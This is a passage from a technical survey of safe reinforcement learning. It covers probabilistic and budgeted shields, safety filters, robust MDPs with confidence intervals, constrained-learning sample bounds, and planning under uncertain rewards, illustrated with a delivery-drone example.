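In *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) studied shields that can use the whole history of the run so far, including the probabilities with which the agent chose its actions. They call a shield safe if every policy stays within the limit when shielded, and fully permissive if it never alters a policy that was already within the limit. When the limit is zero, the absolute shield has both properties. They proved that for every limit ν strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP with five states for which no shield has both.

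The following MDP is enough to prove it. A fair coin toss takes the agent from the start to a left or a right state. In either state, it can play safe or take a gamble that fails with probability w. The other two states are success and failure. Let w be the smaller of 2ν and 1. A policy that gambles only in the left state, or only in the right, fails with probability w/2, which is at most ν. One that gambles in both fails with probability w, which is greater than ν.

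If the coin lands on the left and the agent proposes to gamble, a fully permissive shield has to allow it, because the agent may be following the safe policy that gambles only on the left. If the coin lands on the right, the shield has to allow gambling there for the same reason. But then the shield also never stops an agent that gambles on both sides, even though that agent breaks the limit. The shield cannot tell these agents apart, because they differ only in what they would have done if the coin had landed the other way.

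Heck and colleagues went on to define shields that have one of the two properties in full and a weaker form of the other. Their optimistic shield assumes that the agent behaves as safely as possible on all the branches that the run does not visit. At each step t it lets the agent's choice through if

$$\sum_{k=0}^{t}\Pr(h_k)\,\big[\,Q(s_k,d_k)-V(s_k)\,\big]\;\le\;\nu-V(s_0)$$

Here V(s) is the lowest achievable probability of failure from state s, Q(s_k,d_k) is the lowest achievable probability of failure once the agent has chosen d_k in state s_k, and Pr(h_k) is the probability that the run reaches h_k. The sum is the extra risk the agent has taken along its path. On the four-step chain, taking B at the first step uses up the whole 0.1, and the shield then blocks B. In the coin-toss MDP, the shield allows the gamble on both sides. This shield never alters a safe policy, but it guarantees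 only that each path, taken by itself, could have come from a safe policy.

The pessimistic shield allows risk only when the agent has already behaved so safely that even the most reckless behaviour on the unvisited branches would not break the limit. On the chain, it allows B only at the fourth step, after three safe ones. In the coin-toss MDP, it never allows the gamble. It is always safe, but it blocks many safe policies.

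Saturated shields lie between these two. They are safe, but allowing any additional policy would make them unsafe. In the coin-toss MDP with a limit of 0.5, one saturated shield allows the gamble on the left and another allows it on the right. Others divide the risk, for example by allowing the gamble with a probability of up to 0.3 on the left and up to 0.7 on the right. Every MDP has a saturated shield, but Heck and colleagues give no algorithm that computes one outright.

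One method builds an approximate shield from a log of past runs. It starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions, then goes through the situations and choices in the log one by one. For each, it calculates how often the worst policy would fail if the shield also allowed that choice, and allows it if the failure rate stays within the limit. The order matters because a choice the agent rarely needs can use up some of the permitted risk, leaving too little for a more useful choice later.

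The same construction can run while the agent is operating, as long as it updates the shield only between runs. An update in the middle of a run would break the guarantee. In the coin-toss MDP, a shield updated mid-run would start every run with no gamble allowed, then allow the gamble on whichever side the coin landed.

Heck and colleagues tested the shields on a corridor with a pit, two drone-delivery grids and a power-management problem, with models ranging from 15 to about 87,000 states. They ran each model with a greedy, a timid and a random agent under three limits on the probability of failure, for 36 combinations. One shield judges each action separately and allows it if it adds no more than a fixed amount of risk. With this shield, the probability of failure exceeded the limit in 12 combinations. When the greedy agent ran on power management, the shield allowed every action, and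 the probability of failure was 0.479 even under a limit of 0.01.

The safe shields differed in how much freedom they left the agent. In the smaller drone grid, with the greedy agent and a limit of 0.2, the absolute shield allowed 21% of the agent's choices. The shield built from logs allowed 66% and used the full 0.2, and the one built during operation allowed 54%. With the random agent there, the shield built from logs allowed no more than the absolute one. The pessimistic shield was about as restrictive as the absolute shield in these tests. All the shields had complete knowledge of the MDP, so the proofs had already established which of them would be safe. The experiments add information about permissiveness, but the share of allowed choices measures it imperfectly because the few actions a shield blocks may be the most valuable ones.

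### Budgets that the agent divides in advance

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, seem to have done what the theorem rules out. Their shield keeps the agent within a limit on the probability of failure throughout training, and the agent can still learn the best of all the safe policies. The shield adds a risk budget q to the state, which starts at the limit. Whenever the agent acts, it also has to declare the budget α(s′) that it will have in each possible next state s′. If x_a is the probability with which it chooses action a, the shield requires that

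$$\sum_a x_a\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\alpha(s')\le q\qquad\text{and}\qquad \alpha(s')\ge V(s')\ \text{ for every } s'.$$

The first condition prevents the agent from allocating more risk on average than it has. The second requires every state to receive at least the lowest risk achievable there, so the agent can always stay within its risk budget.

Safety follows from these conditions. An unsafe state has V = 1, so the agent can enter one only with a budget of 1. The budget never rises on average, so if it starts at 0.04, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most 0.04.

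In practice, the values V(s) are approximations. An estimate that is slightly too high makes the shield a little stricter, but one that is too low can void the guarantee. Value iteration, the usual method, approaches V from below, so Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use interval iteration, which also gives upper bounds.

The coin-toss MDP shows why this result does not contradict the theorem. When the limit is 0.5, the gamble always fails, so the agent needs a budget of 1 on any side where it always gambles. Before the toss, it can declare a budget of 1 on the left and 0 on the right, the reverse, or 0.5 on each. It cannot declare 1 on both, because the average would be 1, which exceeds the limit. When the coin lands on the left, the shield can therefore take into account how much risk the agent has reserved for the right. The theorem of Heck and colleagues applies to shields that must evaluate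 a policy without this information.

The declarations enlarge the space of states and actions in which the agent has to learn, which can slow learning. They also mean that the shield no longer works with a finished policy that declares nothing. In tests on small grid worlds, a data-buffer task and a Pacman game with more than 100,000 states, agents under the budget shield stayed within the limit throughout. CPO and a Lagrangian method learned the constraint but failed to optimise the reward. The shield had an advantage in this comparison because it was given the safety-relevant dynamics from the start.

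If the declarations are what reconciles the two results, optimality should suffer when the agent cannot divide its budget freely. *ProSh*, which uses a budget of expected cost, provides a test. It has no model of the environment. Instead it learns an estimate Q_b of the lowest achievable cost, and where the agent's choices would exceed the budget, the shield mixes in the action that looks safest by this estimate. The agent assigns a budget y to each action, and a fixed formula determines the budget x′ in the next state:

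$$x'=y-Q_b(s,a)+Q_b(s')$$

A more dangerous state gets a larger budget, but the agent can't choose how the budget is divided. In the coin-toss MDP, the two sides are equally dangerous, so each gets 0.5. If only the gamble on the left earned a reward, the best safe policy would always take it when on the left, but an agent under this formula could do so only half the time. Accordingly, *ProSh* claims optimality only in deterministic environments, where each action leads to a single next state and the budget doesn't need dividing. Its guarantee on cost during training is also weaker, because it loosens as the error in the learned estimate grows.

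*SC2* (Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, 2026) extends declared budgets to rules that contain probabilities within probabilities. For example, a rule might require that, with probability 0.99, the drone always stays in states from which it has at least a 95% chance of never colliding. For each action and each next state, the agent has to declare the probability with which it will satisfy every part of the rule. The claimed guarantees are again safety at all times, including during training, and optimality among the safe policies.

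For the delivery drone with its limit of 0.04 per flight, the three kinds of shield give different results:

| Shield | What the drone does | Expected return | Collision probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Stays at the depot | 0 | 0 |
| Per action, threshold 0.04 | Always takes the long route | 6 | 0.01 |
| Budgeted, starting at 0.04 | Takes the short route on up to one flight in three | up to 7.33 | up to 0.04 |

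The budget shield produces the same mix as the linear programme, and the same objection applies to it. A crash must have a budget of 1 and a delivery can have a budget of 0, so the first condition becomes the limit on the average collision probability.

### Filters for continuous motion

The models so far have finitely many states, but a real drone's position and speed vary continuously. Heck and colleagues describe the safety filters of control engineering as the counterpart of shields. A safety filter changes the agent's command only when safety requires it.

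One way to build a filter is reachability analysis, which computes the set of all states from which some sequence of commands avoids a collision. It is the continuous-motion version of the backward calculation for the water tank. For a drone that flies straight at a wall at speed v and can brake at a rate of up to b, the set contains every state where the distance x to the wall is at least v²/(2b). At 8 metres per second, with braking of up to 4 metres per second squared, the drone needs 8 metres. A filter that uses the whole set does not intervene until the drone is 8 metres from the wall, then brakes at full strength. The computation needed to find the set grows quickly with the number of dimensions.

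A barrier function is a cheaper alternative. It is a function H of the state that is positive inside a safe set and zero on its edge. In the wall example, the designer could use H = x − v²/(2b). The filter picks the command closest to the agent's that satisfies

$$\frac{dH}{dt}\ge-\kappa H$$

The smaller H is, the more slowly it may shrink, so it never falls below zero. The constant κ sets how abruptly the filter may intervene. With κ = 0.5 per second, the filter starts to brake the drone gently 24 metres from the wall. The drone stays just as safe, but the filter blocks manoeuvres that would also have been safe.

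Whether a filter reduces the return depends on how permissive it is. Suppose that safety is absolute and the filter never alters a safe policy. A safe policy then gets the same return with or without the filter, and any other policy, once filtered, behaves like some safe policy. The highest return under the filter is therefore that of the best safe policy. If we treat the filter as part of the environment, a learning algorithm that converges to the best policy in that environment loses no return in the long run, as long as the filter stays fixed during training and remains in place afterwards. Learning may still be slower or faster. The barrier filter above, by contrast, prevents the drone from ever learning to keep its full speed until 8 metres from the wall, even if that is the best safe policy.

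This argument fails when the limit on the probability of failure is positive, because a shield that is both safe and fully permissive may not exist. A designer who picks a saturated shield before the reward is known may pick the wrong one. In the coin-toss MDP, the shield might allow the gamble only on the left when the reward turns out to be on the right. A budget shield with free declarations avoids this problem because the agent decides where to take the risk as it learns where the reward is.

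## Guarantees when the dynamics must be learned

The proofs about constraints and shields assume the transition probabilities are known. A drone operator has at best a log of past flights, and any finite log is consistent with a range of probabilities. A guarantee therefore has to hold for every probability in that range, or at least for those that are plausible given the log.

### Planning against the worst model

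A robust MDP replaces the transition probabilities P with a set 𝒫 of candidates and judges each policy by its return under the worst of them:

$$\max_\pi\ \min_{P\in\mathcal P}\ J(\pi,P)$$

Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, treats this as a game in which the agent picks a policy and an adversary picks the probabilities. In 2005 Iyengar and, independently, Nilim and El Ghaoui showed how to solve the game step by step if the adversary may choose the probabilities for each state and action without regard to its choices elsewhere. This condition has the name rectangularity. Under it, the highest worst-case return U(s) from state s satisfies a Bellman equation:

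$$U(s)=\max_a\ \min_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\Big[\,r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s')\,U(s')\Big]$$

An algorithm can find U by starting from any guess and applying the right-hand side repeatedly, because each pass multiplies the error by at most γ. If the set consists of an interval for each probability, the inner minimum is easy to find. The algorithm gives every next state the lowest probability its interval allows, then assigns the remaining probability to the worst next states first, up to the top of their intervals.

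Rectangularity can make the agent more cautious than the facts warrant. Suppose a drone flies two legs in opposite directions, and a steady wind blows all day from either the east or the west. The leg with a tailwind has a collision probability of 0.05 and the other leg 0.01, so the flight fails with a probability of about 0.06 either way. A rectangular model allows the wind to reverse between the legs. Its worst case therefore has a tailwind on both, which raises the failure probability to nearly 0.10 and would ground the drone under a limit of 0.08.

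In 2013 Wiesemann and colleagues studied a weaker condition, in which the adversary must choose the probabilities for all the actions in a state together. Sets that meet this condition give less conservative results but make the problem harder to solve, as *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) notes. With no rectangularity at all, the problem is strongly NP-hard even for convex sets, according to *An Efficient Solution to s-Rectangular Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2023), so no algorithm is expected to solve every case quickly. *Dual Formulation for Non-Rectangular Lp Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) explains that part of the difficulty is that applying the Bellman equation repeatedly no longer shrinks the error. One compromise is to tie transitions together across only some of the states, as in *Dynamic Programming-Compatible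 Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2024). The shields below all use the most cautious form, which is also the easiest to compute.

### From flights to intervals

The candidates usually come from counting. If the drone crashed on 1 of 100 flights along the long route, the best single estimate of the collision probability is 0.01, but other values could easily have produced the same result. The 95% Clopper-Pearson interval excludes values so high that the probability of one or fewer collisions would be below 2.5%, and values so low that the probability of one or more would be below 2.5%. For the long route, the interval runs from 0.0003 to 0.054. For the short route, where the operator started with 2 collisions in 20 flights, it runs from 0.012 to 0.317.

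Intervals computed this way from randomly generated logs contain the true probability at least 95% of the time. This is a PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee, a bound that holds with a stated high confidence.

A robust operator plans with the upper ends of both intervals, u_L for the long route and u_S for the short one. The drone may then take the short route with probability p as long as u_L + p(u_S − u_L) ≤ 0.04. The table assumes that the observed collision rates equal the true ones, 0.01 and 0.10.

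| Flights per route | Upper end, long | Upper end, short | Largest share of short flights | Expected return | Collisions in the log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.054 | 0.176 | no policy certified | – | 11 |
| 200 | 0.036 | 0.150 | 4% | 6.15 | 22 |
| 1,000 | 0.018 | 0.120 | 21% | 6.85 | 110 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 0.106 | 30% | 7.19 | 1,100 |
| Known exactly | 0.010 | 0.100 | 33% | 7.33 | – |

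With 100 flights per route, even a drone that always takes the long route might exceed the limit, so the operator cannot certify any policy. With 1,000 flights per route, the drone may take the short route about 21% of the time. Its true collision probability is then 0.029, which is below the limit because the operator has to allow for uncertainty in the rates.

Two 95% confidence intervals are both correct with at least 90% confidence. The policy's safety depends only on their upper ends. Each upper end is too low for at most 2.5% of logs, so the certificate holds with at least 95% confidence.

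If an operator ignored the intervals and planned with the raw collision rates from 100 flights per route, about 47% of possible logs would lead to a policy whose true collision probability is above the limit of 0.04. More flights would make the excess smaller, but the policy would still exceed the limit about half the time, because the plan sets its estimated collision probability right at the limit.

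### Shields on learned intervals

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, apply this idea to the budget shield. With x_a again the probability of action a, the budgets α(s′) that the agent declares for its next states may now average at most its current budget q under the worst candidates:

$$\sum_a x_a\ \max_{p\in\mathcal P(s,a)}\ \sum_{s'}p(s')\,\alpha(s')\ \le\ q.$$

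Each declared budget must also be at least β(s′), an upper bound on the safest policy's failure probability from s′ under the worst candidate. β comes from a robust Bellman equation that minimises over actions and maximises over probabilities.

Four theorems establish the shield's guarantees. First, the agent always has a permitted choice, and every policy the shield permits is safe under every candidate. Second, the shield reduces return very little compared with the best policy that is safe under every candidate, and not at all if β is exact. Third, safety carries over to the real environment if the intervals contain the true probabilities. Fourth, if each interval fails with probability at most τ and there are ψ transitions, all the intervals hold at once with a confidence of at least 1 − ψτ.

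The fourth theorem bounds the loss of return compared with the best safe policy in the real environment. Leaving aside two error terms that vanish with more computation and data, the loss, as a share of the whole range of conceivable returns, is at most

$$\min_{T}\ \Big[\gamma^{T}+\frac{T\eta}{\kappa+T\eta}\Big].$$

Here η is the largest gap between the true distribution over next states and any candidate, and κ is the margin by which some policy satisfies the safety limit under every candidate. The proof uses a policy that follows the best safe policy for T steps, then switches to the safest one, with a little extra caution mixed in throughout. The bound goes to zero slowly as η does. With γ = 0.9, κ = 0.05 and η = 0.001, it allows a loss of 40% of the range.

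Requiring all the intervals to hold at once takes fewer extra samples than one might expect. A model with 4,624 states and four actions could have up to 85 million transitions. Spreading a 5% chance of error over all of them makes each interval only about three times as wide, so the same precision takes roughly ten times as many samples.

Transitions that never appear in the data are a bigger problem. If an action never caused a crash in 1,000 tries, the 95% confidence interval for the crash probability still extends to 0.0037. At that rate, the probability of a crash over 100 such steps would be 31%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that someone supplies the graph of possible transitions or that every possible transition has at least some minimum probability p_min. The second assumption excludes rarer transitions without evidence from the data. Under it, once the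 lower confidence bounds for the observed next states add up to more than 1 − p_min, too little probability remains for an unseen one. For an action that always led to the same state, this takes about 370 samples if p_min is 0.01 and about 3,700 if it is 0.001.

The experiments test the shield on two versions each of three environments. In media streaming, the agent must keep a data buffer from running empty while limiting its use of a fast download rate in one version, and a danger level that fast downloads tend to raise in the other. In a grid world with 225 cells, the agent must avoid bombs or, in the second version, reach a medic within ten steps of touching one. In Pacman, the agent collects coins and must avoid a ghost with a probability of at least 0.95, or 0.5 when the floor is slippery. The Pacman shield ignores the coins, so its model has 4,624 states. The data ranged from 10 to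 20,000 samples per state-action pair, with an overall confidence of 95%.

With few samples, the intervals for slippery Pacman were so wide that no shield could meet the limit. Wherever a robust shield existed, measured safety met the requirement, and the return approached that of a shield built on exact probabilities as the number of samples increased. Shields built on point estimates often had higher returns but frequently fell below the required safety at small and moderate sample sizes, consistent with the drone's 47%.

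Each safety measurement used 45 episodes, 15 from each of three runs. Even with no failures in 45 episodes, the failure probability could be 6%, so the tests could expose a bad shield but could not confirm a limit of 5%. The main evidence that the robust shields are safe is therefore the theorem. The software adds the same spare budget to every next state instead of letting the agent divide it. Like the fixed formula in *ProSh*, this can reduce return, so the optimality theorem does not apply to the tested version.

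All the samples came from a simulator that can start from any state. For Pacman, taking 20,000 samples per state-action pair means more than 92 million samples for each action, many of them right next to the ghost. A real drone cannot start 20,000 times from a point just short of a wall. The intervals also converge to the simulator's probabilities, so if its gusts are too mild, more samples will not reveal the error.

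### Learning under a cost limit

An agent that has to gather its own data can treat an interval in two ways. It can plan optimistically, using the most favourable probabilities, which encourages it to try actions it knows little about. With the log of 100 flights per route, the favourable ends are 0.0003 and 0.049, and an optimistic drone would take the short route on 82% of its flights. Its true collision probability would be 0.083, twice the limit, until new data corrected the estimate. A pessimistic drone plans with the upper ends and cannot certify any policy, so it never takes off or learns that the long route is safe enough. To start flying, it needs a policy that someone already knows to be safe.

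Many methods avoid this choice by collecting data in a simulator and asking only that the final policy be safe. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, worked out how many samples this takes. If the final policy may miss both the best return and the limit by ε, the number grows like

$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2},$$

which is the same as without a constraint. If it must meet the limit exactly, the number grows like

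$$\frac{|S||A|}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2},$$

where ζ is the largest margin by which any policy can meet the limit. Both formulas leave out logarithmic factors.

The difference comes from the Lagrange multiplier, λ. To stay within the true limit despite errors in its estimates, the algorithm plans for a limit that is stricter by t. This lowers the return by up to λt, and λ can be as large as about 1/((1−γ)ζ). To lose no more than ε, the algorithm must keep t below about ε(1−γ)ζ, and its estimates must be at least that accurate. Substituting this smaller error for ε in the first formula gives the second.

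The strict problem therefore takes 1/((1−γ)ζ)² times as many samples. This factor is 100 if the best margin is 10% of the largest possible total cost, and 10,000 if it is 1%. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, so no algorithm can use substantially fewer samples on the hardest problems. Their algorithm again outputs a mixture of policies.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) obtains corresponding rates, with the run length H in place of 1/(1−γ), for an agent that must begin every run at the start rather than at a state it chooses. The extra difficulty of exploring therefore doesn't change the rate. But these bounds are on the number of samples needed to learn a good final policy, and the agent may violate the constraint while collecting them.

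Combining a cost limit with a worst-case model is harder than handling either alone. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) seeks the highest worst-case return among policies that meet the limit under every candidate model. A headwind might be worst for the drone's reward because it slows deliveries, while a tailwind might be worst for collisions. The Lagrangian then combines a return calculated for a headwind with a cost calculated for a tailwind. *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) points out that such a sum is no longer the return in any single environment. Subtracting the weighted cost from the reward and then running an ordinary learning algorithm therefore fails, and so does the usual proof that there is no duality gap.

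That proof relied on averaging state-action frequencies, and *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* shows that under worst-case models the average of two achievable sets of frequencies may not be achievable. Others have closed the duality gap by allowing extra forms of randomisation, but *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* argues that this changes the problem. Even with no gap, the gradients for reward and cost can point in opposite directions because they come from different worst-case models.

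### Shields that adapt while the agent learns

Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, object that building the shield only after collecting data ignores safety during the collection. Their agent learns in the environment itself, knowing which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. After every 1,000 episodes, their method re-estimates the probabilities from everything the agent has seen and computes a new shield.

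The shield permits an action if the agent could then stay safe for 100 steps with a probability of at least 0.95. At the start, the intervals are so wide that a robust shield finds no such action anywhere, so it instead permits the action that looks safest and any that look nearly as safe. A robust shield treats an action with no data like one shown to be dangerous, so it can keep the agent from collecting the data that would show the action is safe. Brorholt and colleagues therefore let the agent ignore the shield on 5% of its steps and take a random action. When they limited exploration to permitted actions, the agent settled on the first acceptable route and, in two of the five test environments, missed better ones.

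In most environments, the adaptive shield allowed about as many violations during training as one with exact probabilities, but substantial risks remained. In one environment, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one where it may slip. When the shield looked at most 75 steps ahead, the agent took the rewarding road and 40.1% of its episodes ended unsafely. None did when the shield looked 100 steps ahead. In another environment, where an aircraft must keep its distance from another, 8.3% of episodes under the final policy were unsafe. The robust shield kept the agent on a mediocre route because the agent had flown it often and the route's intervals were narrow, while safer routes looked worse for lack of data. Worst-case planning can therefore make an agent less safe when it controls which data the agent collects.

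Updating more often did not reliably help. In a task where the agent had to get round a predator, updating every 250 episodes gave a return of −10.74 and an unsafe rate of 9.7%, while updating every 1,000 episodes gave a return of 5.27 and an unsafe rate of 4.5%.

The default intervals in these experiments carry no statistical guarantee. The alternative intervals, based on Hoeffding's inequality, do carry one, but they are as wide for a rare event as for a common one and sometimes stayed too imprecise to be useful. For 1,000 flights at 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of error of 0.043 either way. The upper end for the long route would be 0.053, which is above the limit, compared with 0.018 using Clopper-Pearson.

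An agent can also learn the risk directly, without estimating transitions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) does this for options, which are behaviours lasting several steps, such as driving to the next intersection. A set of hand-written rules gives the probability that a single step is safe. The agent learns from experience the product of these probabilities over a whole option, and the shield makes it less likely to choose options with a low product. On the larger of two city maps, this reduced violations during training by 83% compared with a Lagrangian method. The paper's theorem shows that the quantity to be learned is well defined, but not how many samples are needed to estimate it accurately. The tests also assume correct rules and perfect sensors.

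### Continuous motion and noisy sensors

A real drone has too many possible positions and speeds to count transitions for each one. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a smooth unknown function from examples and gives each prediction an error bar that widens with distance from the data. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models*, Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) use one to predict motion. They also assume a backup controller and a region in which it can keep the system forever.

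Before each action, the shield predicts what would happen if the agent took it and the backup controller then took over. The prediction at each later step is an ellipsoid that should contain the true state with high probability. If all the ellipsoids avoid the obstacles and the last one lies inside the backup region, the agent takes the action. Otherwise the backup controller acts. If each step has a tolerance of 0.0001, a run of 1,000 steps is safe with probability at least 0.9.

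The theorem also needs smooth dynamics, error bars that are accurate with high confidence, and prediction errors that stay close to a normal distribution as they accumulate. In tests on ten environments, the shielded agent committed some violations early in training, before the model was accurate, but none at the end. On a simulated hopping robot, the shield intervened at every step, so the robot earned the reward for staying upright but never learned to hop. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the small region in which the backup controller could guarantee stability. They had derived that controller from the simulator's dynamics, so the method needs some reliable knowledge of the system before learning starts.

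Their model also allows for a limited kind of hidden state, in which the sensors report position and speed with random errors of known size. The first ellipsoid has the spread of the sensor error, and the shield allows an action only if it is safe for nearly all the states inside that ellipsoid. For example, the drone flying at a wall at 8 metres per second needs 8 metres to brake. If its position error has a standard deviation of half a metre and the tolerance is 1 in 100,000, it must start braking about 2.1 metres earlier. This works for errors that are random and of known size, but between tall buildings a satellite signal can be wrong by several metres in the same direction for minutes. Averaging more readings then narrows the estimate around the wrong position. A partially observable MDP can represent such an error as part of the state, but only if the designer knows that it exists.

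### Hazards outside the state description

An interval describes how often something happened under the conditions present during data collection. Suppose the drone's state includes position, speed and battery charge, but not whether a crane stands between the two buildings. The short route has a collision probability of 0.02 without the crane and 0.42 with it. If the crane is there one day in five, the average probability is 0.10, and the interval from 1,000 flights spread over many days is correct. But on a day with the crane, a drone that takes the short route 21% of the time has a collision probability of 0.096, more than twice the limit.

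The result is worse if the operator happened to collect the data on days without the crane. A log of 1,000 flights would then show about 20 collisions, and the upper end of the interval would be 0.031. The short route would pass on its own, and the drone would take it every time, including on days with the crane, when the probability of a collision is 0.42. Ten thousand more flights without the crane would only narrow the interval around 0.02.

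Rectangular worst cases do not help, because the adversary can choose only among candidates consistent with the data. A designer who suspects a crane can widen the intervals by hand, but the extra width comes from judgement and the 95% confidence level does not apply to it. If the designer supplies a graph of possible transitions and leaves one out, the software's calculations will not include that transition.

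An operator can look for missing hazards by checking whether collisions cluster on particular days. If the state description is complete, collisions on separate flights along the same route should be independent, so clustering suggests that something is missing. This test works on the log spread over many days, but the log from the days without a crane would pass it.

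## When the reward or the cost is uncertain

If the reward function leaves out something people care about, the agent cannot discover the omission from a flight log, however long the log is. It can plan cautiously over several possible reward functions, or it can get more information from people.

### Averaging over rewards

As in the linear programme for constrained MDPs, the return J_r(π) of a policy π under a reward function r is the sum of x(s,a)·r(s,a) over all state-action pairs, divided by 1−γ. The time shares x(s,a) depend on the policy and the transition probabilities but not on r, so the return is linear in the reward. Now suppose the agent considers several reward functions possible and gives each a probability b(r). Its expected return is

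$$\sum_r b(r)\,J_r(\pi)=J_{\bar r}(\pi),\qquad\text{where}\quad \bar r(s,a)=\sum_r b(r)\,r(s,a).$$

An agent that maximises expected return therefore behaves as if the average reward function were certain. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) calls this result well known and points out that it assumes the agent cannot learn more about its reward.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that flights between the two buildings disturb patients in a hospital ward, a harm of 30 that the reward function omits. The short route's mean reward is then 10 − 0.1 × 30 = 7, still above the long route's 6. The drone keeps taking the short route on one flight in three, as often as the collision limit allows, and would stop only if the chance of harm rose above 13%. An agent that plans for the worst possible reward never takes the short route, because its reward could be 10 − 30 = −20.

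Averaging gives this harm the same weight as a gust that does 30 units of harm on one flight in ten. The harm from gusts evens out over many flights, but this disturbance happens either on every short flight or on none. A thousand short flights would therefore gain 10,000 with probability 0.9 or lose 20,000 with probability 0.1. The agent plans with the average of these outcomes, 7,000, which is a total the flights would never produce.

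Expected cost is linear in the cost function for the same reason, but the average can be within the limit even when one of the possible cost functions gives a cost above it. Suppose the long route passes a school, and there is a 10% chance that the neighbours would consider the noise of each flight as bad as 0.2 collisions. The long route's average cost is 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.03, which is within the limit of 0.04. If they do, the true cost is 0.21, more than five times the limit. An operator who wants the limit to hold whichever cost function is right has to check the route's cost under each one separately.

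### Caution over a set of rewards

The worst-case planning used in robust MDPs also works with a set of reward functions, but it can be too cautious. Suppose the drone can stay at the depot for a reward of 0, and customers might value a delivery at 6 or at −0.1. A worst-case planner keeps the drone at the depot, giving up a possible 6 to avoid a possible loss of 0.1.

Regan and Boutilier (2012), in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes*, propose minimising the largest regret instead. Regret here is the difference between the policy's return and the best return possible under the same reward function:

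$$\min_\pi\ \max_{r\in\mathcal R}\ \Big[\max_{\pi'}J_r(\pi')-J_r(\pi)\Big]$$

Here 𝓡 is the set of possible reward functions. In the depot example, a drone that follows this rule flies about 98% of the time.

Minimax regret gives a less comfortable answer for the hospital ward. Leaving the collision limit aside, always taking the long route loses 4 if the patients are undisturbed, and always taking the short route loses 26 if they are disturbed. Taking the short route on 13% of flights keeps the expected loss at about 3.5 in either case. The drone would therefore sometimes fly past the ward to avoid missing too many fast deliveries. The rule seems better suited to preferences that are hard to put into numbers than to harms that people would refuse to risk.

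Regan and Boutilier used regret mainly to decide which questions to ask. Their program asks a user whether the reward for a given action in a given state is at least some number b, and each answer halves the remaining interval for that reward. It picks uncertain rewards that come up often under either the current policy or the policy that would make the user regret the current one most. In random problems with 50 unknown rewards, the program needed fewer than 100 questions on average to find a provably optimal policy, even though about 68% of the original uncertainty, measured by the total width of the intervals, remained. In a server-allocation problem with 900 state-action pairs, it asked about only 12% of them.

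These results are encouraging for an operator who has little time to answer questions. However, the answers came from a simulated user with a fixed reward function, and real people may contradict themselves. The exact calculation was practical only for small problems, although an approximation came close. The program can query the user only about distinctions already in its state description.

### The written reward as evidence

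Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, derive the set of possible rewards from the reward function the designer wrote, which they treat as evidence about what the designer wanted. A designer usually picks a reward that works well in the situations they have in mind.

In their model, the reward for a run ξ is a weighted sum of its features φ(ξ), such as the time spent on grass. The designer wants the weights w* but writes the weights w̃ while thinking of an environment M̃. The probability of writing w̃ is

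$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*,\tilde M)\ \propto\ \exp\!\Big(\beta\;\mathbb E\big[\,w^*\!\cdot\phi(\xi)\mid\tilde w,\tilde M\,\big]\Big).$$

The expectation is the true reward an agent would collect in M̃ by following the written weights, and β measures how good the designer is at choosing those weights. Bayes' rule then gives a probability distribution over the true weights, conditional on the written ones.

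The tests used a grid world with grass, dirt and a target. The designer had not considered lava, which was absent from the training map but covered 5% of the test map. An agent that took the written reward literally could drive through it. Any weight on lava would have led to the same behaviour on the training map, so the inverse method treats the written reward as carrying no information about lava. An agent using this method samples several reward functions from the distribution, plans for the worst of them, and goes around the lava.

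In a harder version, the agent had no lava detector and saw only 50 numbers for each cell, drawn from a distribution that depended on the terrain. It still did substantially better than the literal agent. The task was much harder for all the methods when the written reward depended on a classifier trained only on grass, dirt and target cells, because the classifier could mistake lava for a target.

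The planning step has to be cautious because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note, maximising the expected reward would discard the uncertainty they had just computed. But in worst-case planning, adding a constant to a feature can change which action looks best, which doesn't happen in ordinary maximisation. The designer therefore has to choose a reference point for measuring each reward. The average features of the training runs worked best as the reference point in these tests, probably because the test maps were similar to the training map.

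An agent of this kind also avoids good surprises. It would go around a pot of gold just as it goes around lava if the designer had mentioned neither. The method needs its candidate rewards to include a reasonable approximation of the true reward. If no candidate penalises noise near a hospital, the drone cannot become cautious about it.

### Asking before acting

People can label dangers before the agent meets them. DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019) describes a method in which a user scores hypothetical runs generated with a learned model of the environment. Some are runs on which several learned reward models disagree. Others have a very high predicted reward, which can expose loopholes, or a very low one, which shows the user likely dangers. A fourth type is chosen to reach unfamiliar states. In a small navigation task, the agent learned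 where a trap was without entering it and later had a crash rate of 0%. The users were again simulated, and the method needs a dynamics model good enough to produce realistic dangers.

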